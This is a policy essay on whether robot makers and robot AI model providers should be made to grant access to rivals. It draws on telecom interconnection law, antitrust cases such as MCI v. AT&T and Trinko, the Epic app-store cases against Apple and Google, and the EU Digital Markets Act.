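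The regulator also has to include the cost of failed training attempts, or it will set the fee far too low. If every second attempt produces a useless model, the successful ones must earn $1,800 a day, which raises the fee to $30 and the price of an hour to $40.

### What would connect to what?

Robots could need access rules at three points: where a model runs on a robot's body, where a robot takes orders from a fleet manager (the software that assigns work in a building), and where a fleet gets customers from a booking app.

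The Robot Operating System (ROS) is the best-known shared software in robotics. Despite its name, it is a free set of tools that lets the programs on a robot exchange messages. For example, a camera's software sends out images in a standard form that any navigation program can read. ABI Research's *Chipset Vendors Weaponize ROS* estimated in 2024 that close to half of the autonomous mobile robots in use depended on ROS for some critical function. Makers of industrial arms mostly did not depend on it. KUKA, FANUC and ABB had helped create ROS drivers for their arms, but customers used these mainly in research and in newer jobs such as stacking pallets.

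ROS doesn't give anyone a right of access, so a maker can use it throughout a robot and still lock out every other firm's software. According to *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI*, a 2026 forum post promoting its writer's own robot platform, most robots marketed as open have open messaging, partly open algorithms and closed hardware. The post also claimed that changing a single word would switch its software from a simulated robot to a real one. Other users objected that sensors behave differently in simulation and on real robots and need retuning for each task, and the writer conceded the point. A model may therefore work badly on a new robot even if it can connect to it.

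VDA 5050 is the main standard for linking robots to fleet managers. The German carmakers' association VDA developed it with the machinery association VDMA. The fleet manager sends a vehicle its route as a series of points and the paths between them, and the vehicle reports its position, battery level, load and faults. A factory can therefore run vehicles from several makers under one fleet manager. Each vehicle handles its own steering, while the fleet manager makes traffic decisions. The standard grew out of European car plants and is best established in European factories and warehouses. It was designed for vehicles that carry things, so it is of little use for a humanoid that packs boxes.

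In 2021 the American group MassRobotics published a standard that lets robots from different makers report their location and status, but not receive commands. Open-RMF, free software that began with hospitals in Singapore, coordinates robot fleets from different makers with each other and with a building's lifts and doors.

| Connection | What passes across it | Shared interfaces | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
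| Model and robot body | Images, joint positions, movement commands | ROS on many mobile robots, makers' own kits on most arms | Permission to install another firm's model |
| Robot and fleet manager | Orders, position, battery, faults | VDA 5050, MassRobotics, Open-RMF | Work with arms and hands |
| Fleet and booking app | Jobs, addresses, prices, free robots | Mostly private contracts | A common standard in wide use |

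The newest efforts concern the first row. AgiBot, for example, plans to develop common interfaces for humanoids with the OpenAtom Foundation, but these would bind only the makers that choose to join.

### Robots don't call each other

Telephone customers want their network to connect with others so that they can call the people on them. A hospital that runs one company's robot model gains nothing directly when a hotel across town gets access to the same model, or when the hospital's robots can exchange messages with the hotel's. Robots that share a corridor benefit from a connection, but the building's owner can usually insist on one. Robot taxis also benefit from a shared booking app, but most other robots don't.

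The closer parallel is the duty to lease the local loop. A newcomer needed the loop because it couldn't build another, and a fleet owner might need a dominant model for the same reason. So far it would have alternatives, because several companies sell or give away robot models and a small one can be cheap to train. Congress also knew in 1996 exactly which companies were the incumbents. A robot law would need another way to identify dominant providers, such as their share of the robots in use, and the leading provider could change before a regulator finished measuring those shares.

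The case for a duty of access may be strongest for the robot's body. Once a factory owns 50 humanoids, only the maker can decide whether another firm's model may run on them. The telephone industry had a similar dispute well before 1996. AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines until 1968, when the FCC ruled in the *Carterfone* case that they could attach anything that didn't harm the network. AT&T then made customers rent a protective connecting device from it. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with its own system for approving equipment.

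A *Carterfone* rule for robots would let owners install any approved model on machines they have bought. Because the owner has already paid for the robot's body, regulators wouldn't have to set an hourly fee for using it, which would avoid the hardest part of the 1996 Act. The rule wouldn't help a fleet owner who has no substitute for an expensive model.

### Two court tests

If no special law gives a firm the access it needs, the firm can try antitrust law. The leading American case is the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). MCI, a young company that sold private long-distance lines to businesses, needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers. AT&T refused some of the connections. MCI won an injunction in a lower court, but an appeals court lifted it in 1974, and AT&T immediately dismantled the connections it had made. Eight days after the appeals ruling,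 the FCC decided that MCI had been entitled to the connections.

Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup* gives the four things that a plaintiff must prove under this decision:

1. A monopolist controls an essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denied the competitor its use.
4. Providing access is feasible.

MCI won its claim over AT&T's local wires, which it couldn't have duplicated. It lost its claim to use AT&T's lines between cities, because building such lines was MCI's main business. A fleet owner that trains its own model for some jobs could similarly weaken its case for access to another firm's model, since that firm would cite the training as proof that the owner doesn't need access.

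In 2026, the claim that a robot model is essential would probably fail on the second of these elements. A repair firm that can't get the only diagnostic program for a maker's robots would have a better argument. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* calls the test circular, because a court has to think the facility essential before it can apply the elements meant to decide whether it is. Lipsky and Sidak, in *Essential Facilities*, liken an essential facility to a natural monopoly and argue that judges should first ask how complicated it would be to administer access.

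The Supreme Court added much larger obstacles in 2004. Verizon, the incumbent in New York, had mishandled orders from rivals that were leasing parts of its network, and regulators had penalized it. A law firm that bought its local service from one of those rivals then sued under antitrust law. Scalia (2004), writing for the court in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko*, rejected the claim. He reasoned that the 1996 Act already gave rivals access, so the essential-facilities doctrine "serves no purpose" there, and that antitrust courts would often make mistakes judging such technical complaints. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* notes that the court neither recognized nor repudiated the doctrine.

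No robot regulator exists to fine a provider that mishandles its rivals' requests, so that part of the court's reasoning wouldn't protect a robot firm. But the court also raised broader objections, warning that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest and turns courts into "central planners" who must set prices and quantities, in a passage reproduced in the Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency*. A robot firm that has never licensed its model could rely on those objections and on the court's narrow reading of *Aspen Skiing* in the same case.

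Maurer and Scotchmer describe in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* how the European Commission revived the doctrine in its case against Microsoft while it nearly disappeared from American law.

### Treating AI as a utility

MCI sued AT&T in 1974 and won, but a jury didn't set the final damages until 1985. Delays like this are one reason the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want rules that apply before any harm occurs. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they propose applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities to AI. That law's tools include keeping firms out of neighbouring businesses, requiring products to work together, banning discrimination between customers and controlling prices.

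The paper divides the AI business into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that this structure is stable enough to regulate even though the products change quickly. Its evidence is strongest for chips and cloud computing, where it puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80% to 95% and counts three dominant cloud companies. It also argues that open models are unlikely to solve the problem, because anyone who runs one still needs the chips and often the cloud. This applies only partly to robots. Training a robot model takes a data centre, but a model that runs on the robot doesn't need constant access to a cloud company. The robot's body is also a further layer, which the paper leaves out.

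Two of their other proposals avoid setting a fee by regulation. One is a public option, a model that the government pays for. In the robot-hour example, the government could spend $900 a day on training and license the model for free. Customers would gain $966 a day more than under a fee that just covers training, so the net benefit would be only $66 a day. A gain that small is a weak case for a public model unless private firms won't train one at all.

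The other is a cooperative, in which fleet owners would jointly own the provider and charge themselves the $11.46. Their main temptation would be to keep newcomers out. In the *Terminal Railroad* case of 1912, a group of railways controlled the bridges and stations that any train needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis, and the Supreme Court ordered them to admit other railways on equal terms.

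### Safety and interfaces that stop changing

Robot makers would object that an outside model could make their machines dangerous and leave them responsible for its faults. The concern is serious, but it is also a convenient excuse for obstructing outside models. AT&T insisted on a "clean interface" between its equipment and MCI's, which meant connecting them on the customer's premises, even though an internal AT&T study had found that such connections duplicated equipment, degraded service and raised costs. A robot maker could admit outside models but send them delayed camera images, or limit the robot to half speed when they control it, in the name of safety.

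A regulator could reduce both risks by approving outside models for particular bodies and requiring safety functions that no model can change. The small research robot in the forum post has an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors through a physical relay, so software can't override it. Stopping a humanoid safely is harder because it may fall on someone when it loses power.

An official interface could also hold back better designs. The LAP model describes movements in words and SkelWAM represents an arm as a skeleton, so a rule that fixed the format as raw motor commands would have suited neither. The 1996 Act is more flexible. It requires connection wherever technically feasible and advance notice of changes, but the statute itself does not specify the form of the connection. Under a similar rule, a robot maker could redesign its interface as often as it liked, provided that outside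 developers got the new version when its own engineers did.

### What happened after 1996

The early figures didn't support the telephone incumbents' argument that cheap access would discourage investment because nobody would build what they could lease. New entrants told the Supreme Court that they had invested $55 billion by the end of 2000, and the incumbents spent more than $100 billion in the same period. By June 2001, 33% of entrants were using their own facilities, 23% were reselling the incumbents' service and 44% were leasing parts of their networks. The justices accepted that cheap access to the most expensive part of a network could encourage entrants to build the rest. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, replied that firms don't compete over the facilities they share.

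These figures come from the peak of a telecommunications bubble, and nobody can say how much the firms would have invested without the Act. Many entrants went bankrupt when the bubble burst. In 2002 and again in 2004, a federal appeals court struck down much of the FCC's list of network parts that had to be leased. The FCC then phased out the duty to lease the switches that most residential competitors relied on. Competitors had won nearly a fifth of local lines by the end of 2004. The two largest, AT&T and MCI, then sold themselves to companies descended from AT&T's old local monopolies, with Verizon buying MCI.

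Lasting competition came mostly from cable and mobile companies, which had their own connections to customers. Leasing access gave customers a choice for a few years, but it depended on rules that the courts kept reopening. Just settling how to calculate the price took more than six years, and a robot model would go through many versions in that time.

Leasing could be a better first step for robot firms than it was for telephone companies. Leasing a loop brought a telephone company no closer to having its own wire, but a fleet owner that leases a model collects recordings every day that it could use to train a replacement, if its licence allows it.

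## What do the app-store cases imply for robots?

Telephone companies owned the wires their rivals wanted to lease, but a robot often belongs to the customer. Its maker can still decide which software runs on it and what outside developers pay. Apple and Google have this kind of control over phones, and since 2020 courts and regulators in several countries have been deciding how far they may use it.

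Two kinds of robotics firm could end up in a position like Apple's or Google's. A robot maker could choose which models and skills to allow on its machines, as Apple does with iPhone apps. A model provider could choose which makers' robots to support and set conditions on what else those makers install, as Google has done with Android, the operating system it licenses to phone makers.

### Epic against Apple

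In August 2020 Epic Games slipped code into its video game Fortnite that let players pay Epic directly instead of through Apple's and Google's payment systems, which took 30% of each purchase. Both companies removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued them on the same day.

Apple's contract barred developers from distributing iPhone apps outside its App Store, using another payment system inside an app, or adding links to cheaper ways of paying. Whether this broke antitrust law depended partly on which products competed. Epic proposed a market for distributing iPhone and iPad apps, in which Apple was the only seller. Apple proposed a market for all video games on any device. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, chose game purchases on phones and tablets, where Apple's share was 52% to 57%. After Fortnite left the App Store, iPhone players moved about 87% of their Fortnite spending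 to other devices, which suggested that Apple faced competition.

Epic appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), the court found legal errors in the judge's reasoning but upheld the result. It would not treat one brand's add-ons as a separate market because Epic had offered no evidence that iPhone buyers were unaware of Apple's rules.

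Epic did prove harm in the wider market. Apple had set its commission without regard to its costs, and the App Store's operating margin had exceeded 75% for years. Apple then had to justify its rules. The courts accepted that the rules made phones safer and compensated Apple for its technology, but not that these benefits required a 30% commission.

Epic finally had to describe a much less restrictive system that would work almost as well at little extra cost. It pointed to Macs, which can run apps from anywhere but warn users about those that Apple hasn't scanned. The scans are automated, whereas a human reviewer might notice, for example, that a tic-tac-toe game has no reason to ask for health data. Epic also suggested adding human review but never explained how Apple would collect payment for its technology, and Epic's federal claims failed.

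Epic won only its claim against Apple's ban on links to other ways of paying, under California's unfair competition law. The judge's 2021 order required Apple to allow the links but did not address commissions. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that Apple allowed the links in January 2024 and charged 27% on purchases made within seven days of a tap. A developer who also paid a card processor 3% saved nothing, and by May 2024 only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

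In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on these purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December, but said Apple could eventually charge for the costs necessary to support the links. The rate is still zero. Apple has asked for 15% on standard apps and 5% on small developers' apps, while Epic says Apple's own figures justify no commission.

On 11 January 2027, the Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for breaking the spirit of an order whose text didn't mention the conduct. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Spotify and Microsoft also support Epic. Whatever the court decides, an order that made a robot maker allow other firms' models on its robots would achieve little if the maker could still set the fee.

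### Epic against Google

Android phones, unlike iPhones, could always run other app stores. In 2018 Epic tried to use this freedom by offering Fortnite from its own website. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), players had to go through more than 15 steps to install it, including warnings that the game came from an "unknown source". The warnings were the same for a trusted developer as for an obvious fraud, and 35% of the people who started the process gave up.

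Google also made deals that kept other stores weak. It effectively required phone makers to put its Play Store on the home screen, and it shared revenue with some leading phone makers on terms that left the Play Store as the only store installed. Under an initiative called Project Hug, it gave cash and other benefits to 22 leading game developers that agreed not to launch on other Android stores. By 2020 the Play Store accounted for 95% of Android app downloads in the United States.

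In December 2023 a jury found that Google had monopolized the markets for distributing Android apps and for billing inside them, worldwide except in China. Google argued that Epic was bound by the ruling in its earlier case against Apple, which had put Apple and Google in one market. The appeals court disagreed because the right market depends on the harm the plaintiff alleges. As an example, it noted that McDonald's competes with Chick-fil-A in fast food but not in hamburgers.

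Judge James Donato ordered Google to stop paying for exclusivity, carry rival stores inside the Play Store and let those stores offer the Play Store's catalogue of apps. Google objected that courts shouldn't force a company to deal with its rivals, and cited *Trinko*, a telephone case that makes such claims hard to win. The appeals court replied that *Trinko* limits what counts as a violation, but doesn't stop a judge from ordering access after a company has otherwise broken the law. According to evidence in the case, sharing the catalogue would cost Google less than $1 million.

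Epic and Google later proposed a milder settlement. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the economist Nancy Rose, who told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help rival stores overcome Google's lead "in a timely manner". The companies withdrew it in July 2026. *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Google said it would admit rival stores to the American Play Store from 22 July and give them access to every app whose developer doesn't opt out. *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the judge gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warnings. The original order ends on 1 November 2027, so unless the judge extends it, rival stores will get about 15 months of help instead of three years.

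### Why the closed system did better

Apple won most of its case despite allowing no rival stores, while Google allowed them and lost. Apple had no other phone makers to pay and no rival iPhone stores to suppress, and its rules had hardly changed since the App Store opened. Google advertised an open system and then signed contracts that undermined it. Also, a judge decided Apple's case, while a jury decided Google's.

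A cautious robot maker could conclude that it should run only its own model from the first sale and say so in the contract. A model provider that supplies many makers would run a greater risk of an antitrust claim if it paid them to leave out a competing model or store. AgiBot lets other firms build on its operating system, so it could face such a claim in an American court. Figure uses its own model on its own robots, so it has no other robot maker to make such a deal with.

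However, closed systems aren't immune from antitrust law. The court agreed that Apple's rules harmed competition, and a better-prepared plaintiff might propose a workable alternative. A maker that opens its robots to attract developers and closes them later would be in a weaker legal position than Apple, because its early customers couldn't have known about the change. The Justice Department sued Apple in 2024 over other iPhone restrictions, and a judge refused to dismiss that case in June 2025.

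### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The European Union decided to regulate the largest platforms directly instead of proving harm in each case. Under its Digital Markets Act, which it adopted in 2022, the European Commission designates certain companies as gatekeepers for particular services. A gatekeeper with a phone operating system and an app store must

- let users install apps and app stores from elsewhere
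- let developers use other payment systems and tell customers about cheaper offers
- give other firms free access to the hardware and software features that its own products use
- offer developers fair and non-discriminatory terms in its app store

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper such as Apple may restrict outside apps to protect the device, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple in detail how to open iPhone features to other companies' watches and headphones. A similar order for robots could cover access to joint sensors and motor control.

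Apple allowed rival app stores in the EU in 2024, but charged developers on its new terms €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, after the first million. The developer of a free app with 5 million first installations in a year would have owed €2 million even if the app earned nothing. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about other offers, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026).

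Apple (2026) then announced new terms that replaced the fee per installation with a commission from 1 October. The table shows what a developer paying the standard rates keeps from a €100 sale. It assumes card processing costs 3% and a rival store charges 12%, as Epic's computer store did at the time of the trial.

| How the developer sells | Apple's commission | Other costs | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
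| App Store, Apple's payment system | €26 | none | €74 |
| App Store, another payment system | €20 | €3 | €77 |
| App Store, link to the developer's website | €15 | €3 | €82 |
| Rival store | €5 | €12 | €83 |

Most developers qualify for lower rates, such as 15% with Apple's payment system. Apple still checks every app, including those from rival stores, and collects a commission on them. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, thinks the EU "got tricked or surrendered". He quotes a critic who argues that the Act entitles developers to reach iPhone users without any contract with Apple. The Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor them.

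### Could a robot platform be a gatekeeper?

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. The service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

No robot maker is close to the threshold of 45 million users. An average EU household has a little over two people, so a maker would need roughly 20 million home robots in the EU, even if everyone at home counted as a user. Makers worldwide shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. A factory with 500 robots would probably count as one user, so makers of industrial robots might never reach the threshold, however much the robots' owners depended on them.

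The Commission can designate a service that falls short of the numerical thresholds. It did so in April 2024 with the iPad's operating system, which had too few end users but 11 times the required number of business users. It can also act early if a company is likely to gain an entrenched position soon. But the iPad nearly met the end-user threshold, and no robot is close to meeting it.

The Act also covers only listed types of service. A robot's operating system and skill store would fit the list. AI models aren't on it, but virtual assistants are, and their definition includes software that takes requests and "controls connected physical devices". That could describe a robot model that responds to spoken instructions. Alphabet is already a gatekeeper for Android and other services, but the duties that come with that status wouldn't automatically extend to Gemini Robotics.

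Britain's law is more flexible. Its competition regulator can give a firm "strategic market status" in any digital activity if the firm has entrenched power there and turnover above £1 billion in Britain or £25 billion worldwide. The regulator doesn't need to count users. It designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms in October 2025, and the two companies have since offered commitments on how they review and rank apps. Japan's law, which took full effect in December 2025, requires Apple and Google to allow rival app stores and payment systems. It covers only smartphones, so Japan would need a new law to regulate robot platforms in the same way.

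### Did the remedies lower prices?

Commissions have come down. Google cut its rate to 15% in some cases seven months after Epic sued, and Apple's standard EU rate is now 26%, down from 30%. Competition also lowered commissions on computer games, without a court order. Steam, the largest store, had long charged 30% but cut its rate to 20% for its best-selling games after Epic opened a competing store.

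Consumers have gained less. In a 2025 study that Apple paid for, economists at the consulting firm Analysis Group looked at about three months of EU sales on which Apple's commission had fallen by an average of 10 percentage points. Developers kept the price the same or raised it for about 91% of products. The study is short and its sponsor had an interest in the answer, but the result isn't surprising. Suppose 100 − p customers buy an app at a price of p dollars, each sale costs the developer c, and the store takes a share t. The developer's best price is

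p = 50 + c / (2(1 − t))

Supplying another copy of a game costs almost nothing, so c is roughly zero and the developer's best price is about $50 whatever the commission. A robot skill may cost more to supply, because the developer has to help each customer set it up. If that help costs $20 per customer, cutting the commission from 30% to 15% lowers the best price from $64.29 to $61.76.

Other evidence suggests that developers pass on more. Epic charged $7.99 instead of $9.99 for the same Fortnite currency when players paid it directly. In October 2025 a British tribunal found that Apple's commissions were unfairly high and that developers had passed half of the overcharge on to customers. Apple said it would appeal.

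The larger benefit of a lower commission may be apps that nobody would otherwise have made. The $500 skill for AgiBot's robots would earn its developer about $260,000 at a 30% commission and $319,000 at 15%. If it cost $300,000 to develop, it would be worth making only at the lower rate.

Rival stores have grown slowly. Epic's mobile store had 29 million installations by the end of 2024, against a target of 100 million, and Setapp Mobile, one of the first alternative iPhone stores in the EU, closed in February 2026. Epic reported that the share of iPhone users who gave up while installing its store fell from 65% to about 25% after Apple simplified the process in 2025. A robot maker could similarly discourage owners from using other companies' skills by making them reset the robot or sign a waiver first.

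### A robot maker that takes 30%

Suppose a company sells home humanoids for $20,000 each. It allows only its own AI model to run on them, lets outside developers sell skills through its store and takes 30% of the price of each skill. A typical owner spends $600 a year on skills, so the company collects $180 a year in commission, or $900 over five years.

A skill developer suing in the United States would want the court to define the market as skills for this company's robots, where the company has 100% of sales. It would help the developer that owners won't replace a $20,000 machine to avoid $180 a year, and that few buyers can predict how many skills they will want. But if the company told buyers about the store and its commission, the claim would fail as Epic's did. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticizes this high bar. The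 court would probably use a wider market, such as skills for all home robots. A company with 20% of that market would almost certainly win, while one with Apple's share of more than half would have to defend its rules.

The evidence of harm would depend on how many robots the company had sold. Suppose running the store and testing skills costs $15 million a year with 100,000 robots in use, and $30 million with a million.

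| | 100,000 robots | 1 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Skill sales a year | $60 million | $600 million |
| Commission at 30% | $18 million | $180 million |
| Store's operating margin | 17% | 83% |
| Commission that would just cover costs | 25% | 5% |

The same 30% looks ordinary in the first column and worse than Apple's in the second. The appeals court allowed Apple to charge a cost-based fee for links, but a fee of that kind would therefore do little to help the first developers on a new robot.

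A model provider that the company shuts out would have an even weaker case, because it has no contract with the company and American courts rarely force a firm to deal with a rival. A robot owner could argue that the company ties its model to the robot's body, and the two look like separate products, since many of Unitree's customers buy a body and program it themselves. But the company could still defend the tie on safety grounds, because the Ninth Circuit weighed the benefits of Apple's software tie against its harms instead of banning it outright.

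The most likely American remedy is the one Epic won against Apple, which would let developers tell robot owners about cheaper ways to pay. An order like the one against Google, which gave rival stores access to its app catalogue, would require proof of conduct like Project Hug. Such an order would also help rival robot stores less than it helps rival Android stores, because a skill for one robot body often won't work on another.

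EU law would treat the skill developer better. Even if the Digital Markets Act didn't apply, Article 102 of the EU treaty would still ban firms from abusing a dominant position. The Commission sometimes defines markets narrowly. When it fined Apple €1.8 billion in March 2024 over its rules for music-streaming apps, it found Apple dominant in distributing those apps to iPhone and iPad users. By that reasoning, a maker with a fifth of all home robots could be dominant over developers who need to reach its owners.

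A 2025 ruling on Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen, would help a developer whose skill a robot company rejected. Google had refused an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm that has opened a platform to other companies' apps may break the law by refusing one, even if the app could survive without the platform. The firm can refuse if the app would endanger the platform's security or if admitting it is technically impossible. Otherwise it must make the app work within a reasonable time, and can charge a fair price for doing so.

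A model provider couldn't easily use this ruling against the company in the example, which has never opened its robots to outside models. The provider would have to meet an older, stricter test, which requires showing that access to these robots was indispensable to its business. It would probably fail, because it could sell to other makers. European law therefore also gives a maker some reason to keep other models out from the start. A dominant model provider that already supported many makers' robots might have to support another maker's, if that maker paid for the adaptation.

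### Safety and competition between whole systems

Safety is a serious argument for closed systems. A bad phone app can steal money or photographs, but a faulty skill can make a 60-kilogram robot fall on a child. Reviewers can't judge a skill by reading its code alone, because a movement that is safe in one kitchen may knock over a pan in another. The company that built the robot knows its weaknesses best, and customers will blame that company for an accident even if someone else wrote the skill.

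The risk of injury justifies testing skills and limiting the robot's force and speed, but it doesn't justify a particular commission, as the courts found in Apple's case. A robot maker that tests skills also has an interest in failing those that compete with its own. Independent laboratories already test electrical goods for many manufacturers, and could do the same for skills. A robot can also hurt guests and neighbours, who didn't choose it, so a common safety standard for all makers would protect them better than each maker's own rules.

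When nobody can say which system is safer, the outcome depends on who has to prove it. Epic had to show that its alternative would protect iPhone users almost as well as Apple's system. The order against Google instead requires Google to show that its technical requirements are "strictly necessary" for safety. Suppose skills from a robot maker's own store cause one serious injury in 10 million hours of robot work. To show with 95% confidence that its skills are no worse, a rival store would need about 30 million hours without a serious injury, or 2,000 hours on each of AgiBot's 15,000 robots. A young robot industry can't produce that evidence, so requiring it from newcomers would keep them out, while requiring it from the maker could let some dangerous skills in.

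The other main defence is that customers can choose between whole systems. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that people who value security can buy an iPhone and pay slightly more for apps, while people who want low prices can buy an Android phone. In surveys, 50% to 62% of iPhone users called security and privacy an important part of their choice. Truth on the Market's *Untangling the 9th Circuit's Ruling in Epic Games v Apple* (2023) mentions a stronger version of this argument, in which competition for the first sale makes up for high prices later. If several companies sold equally good home robots, the one that expected $900 in commissions from a customer would have to cut its robot's price by about $900 to win the sale.

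That offset protects the average buyer only while the first sale is competitive. It doesn't help a developer whose skill isn't worth making at a 30% commission. The maker can also raise the commission after the sale, when the owner can no longer get a lower purchase price in return.

Barnett argues that digital leaders lose their position more often than regulators assume, and cites Nokia and BlackBerry, which once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones. Both lost to the iPhone and Android, but no third system has seriously challenged those two for more than a decade. Robotics today looks more like the phone business before the iPhone. Makers' shares of humanoid shipments still change quickly, and a customer who dislikes one maker's rules can choose among many others.
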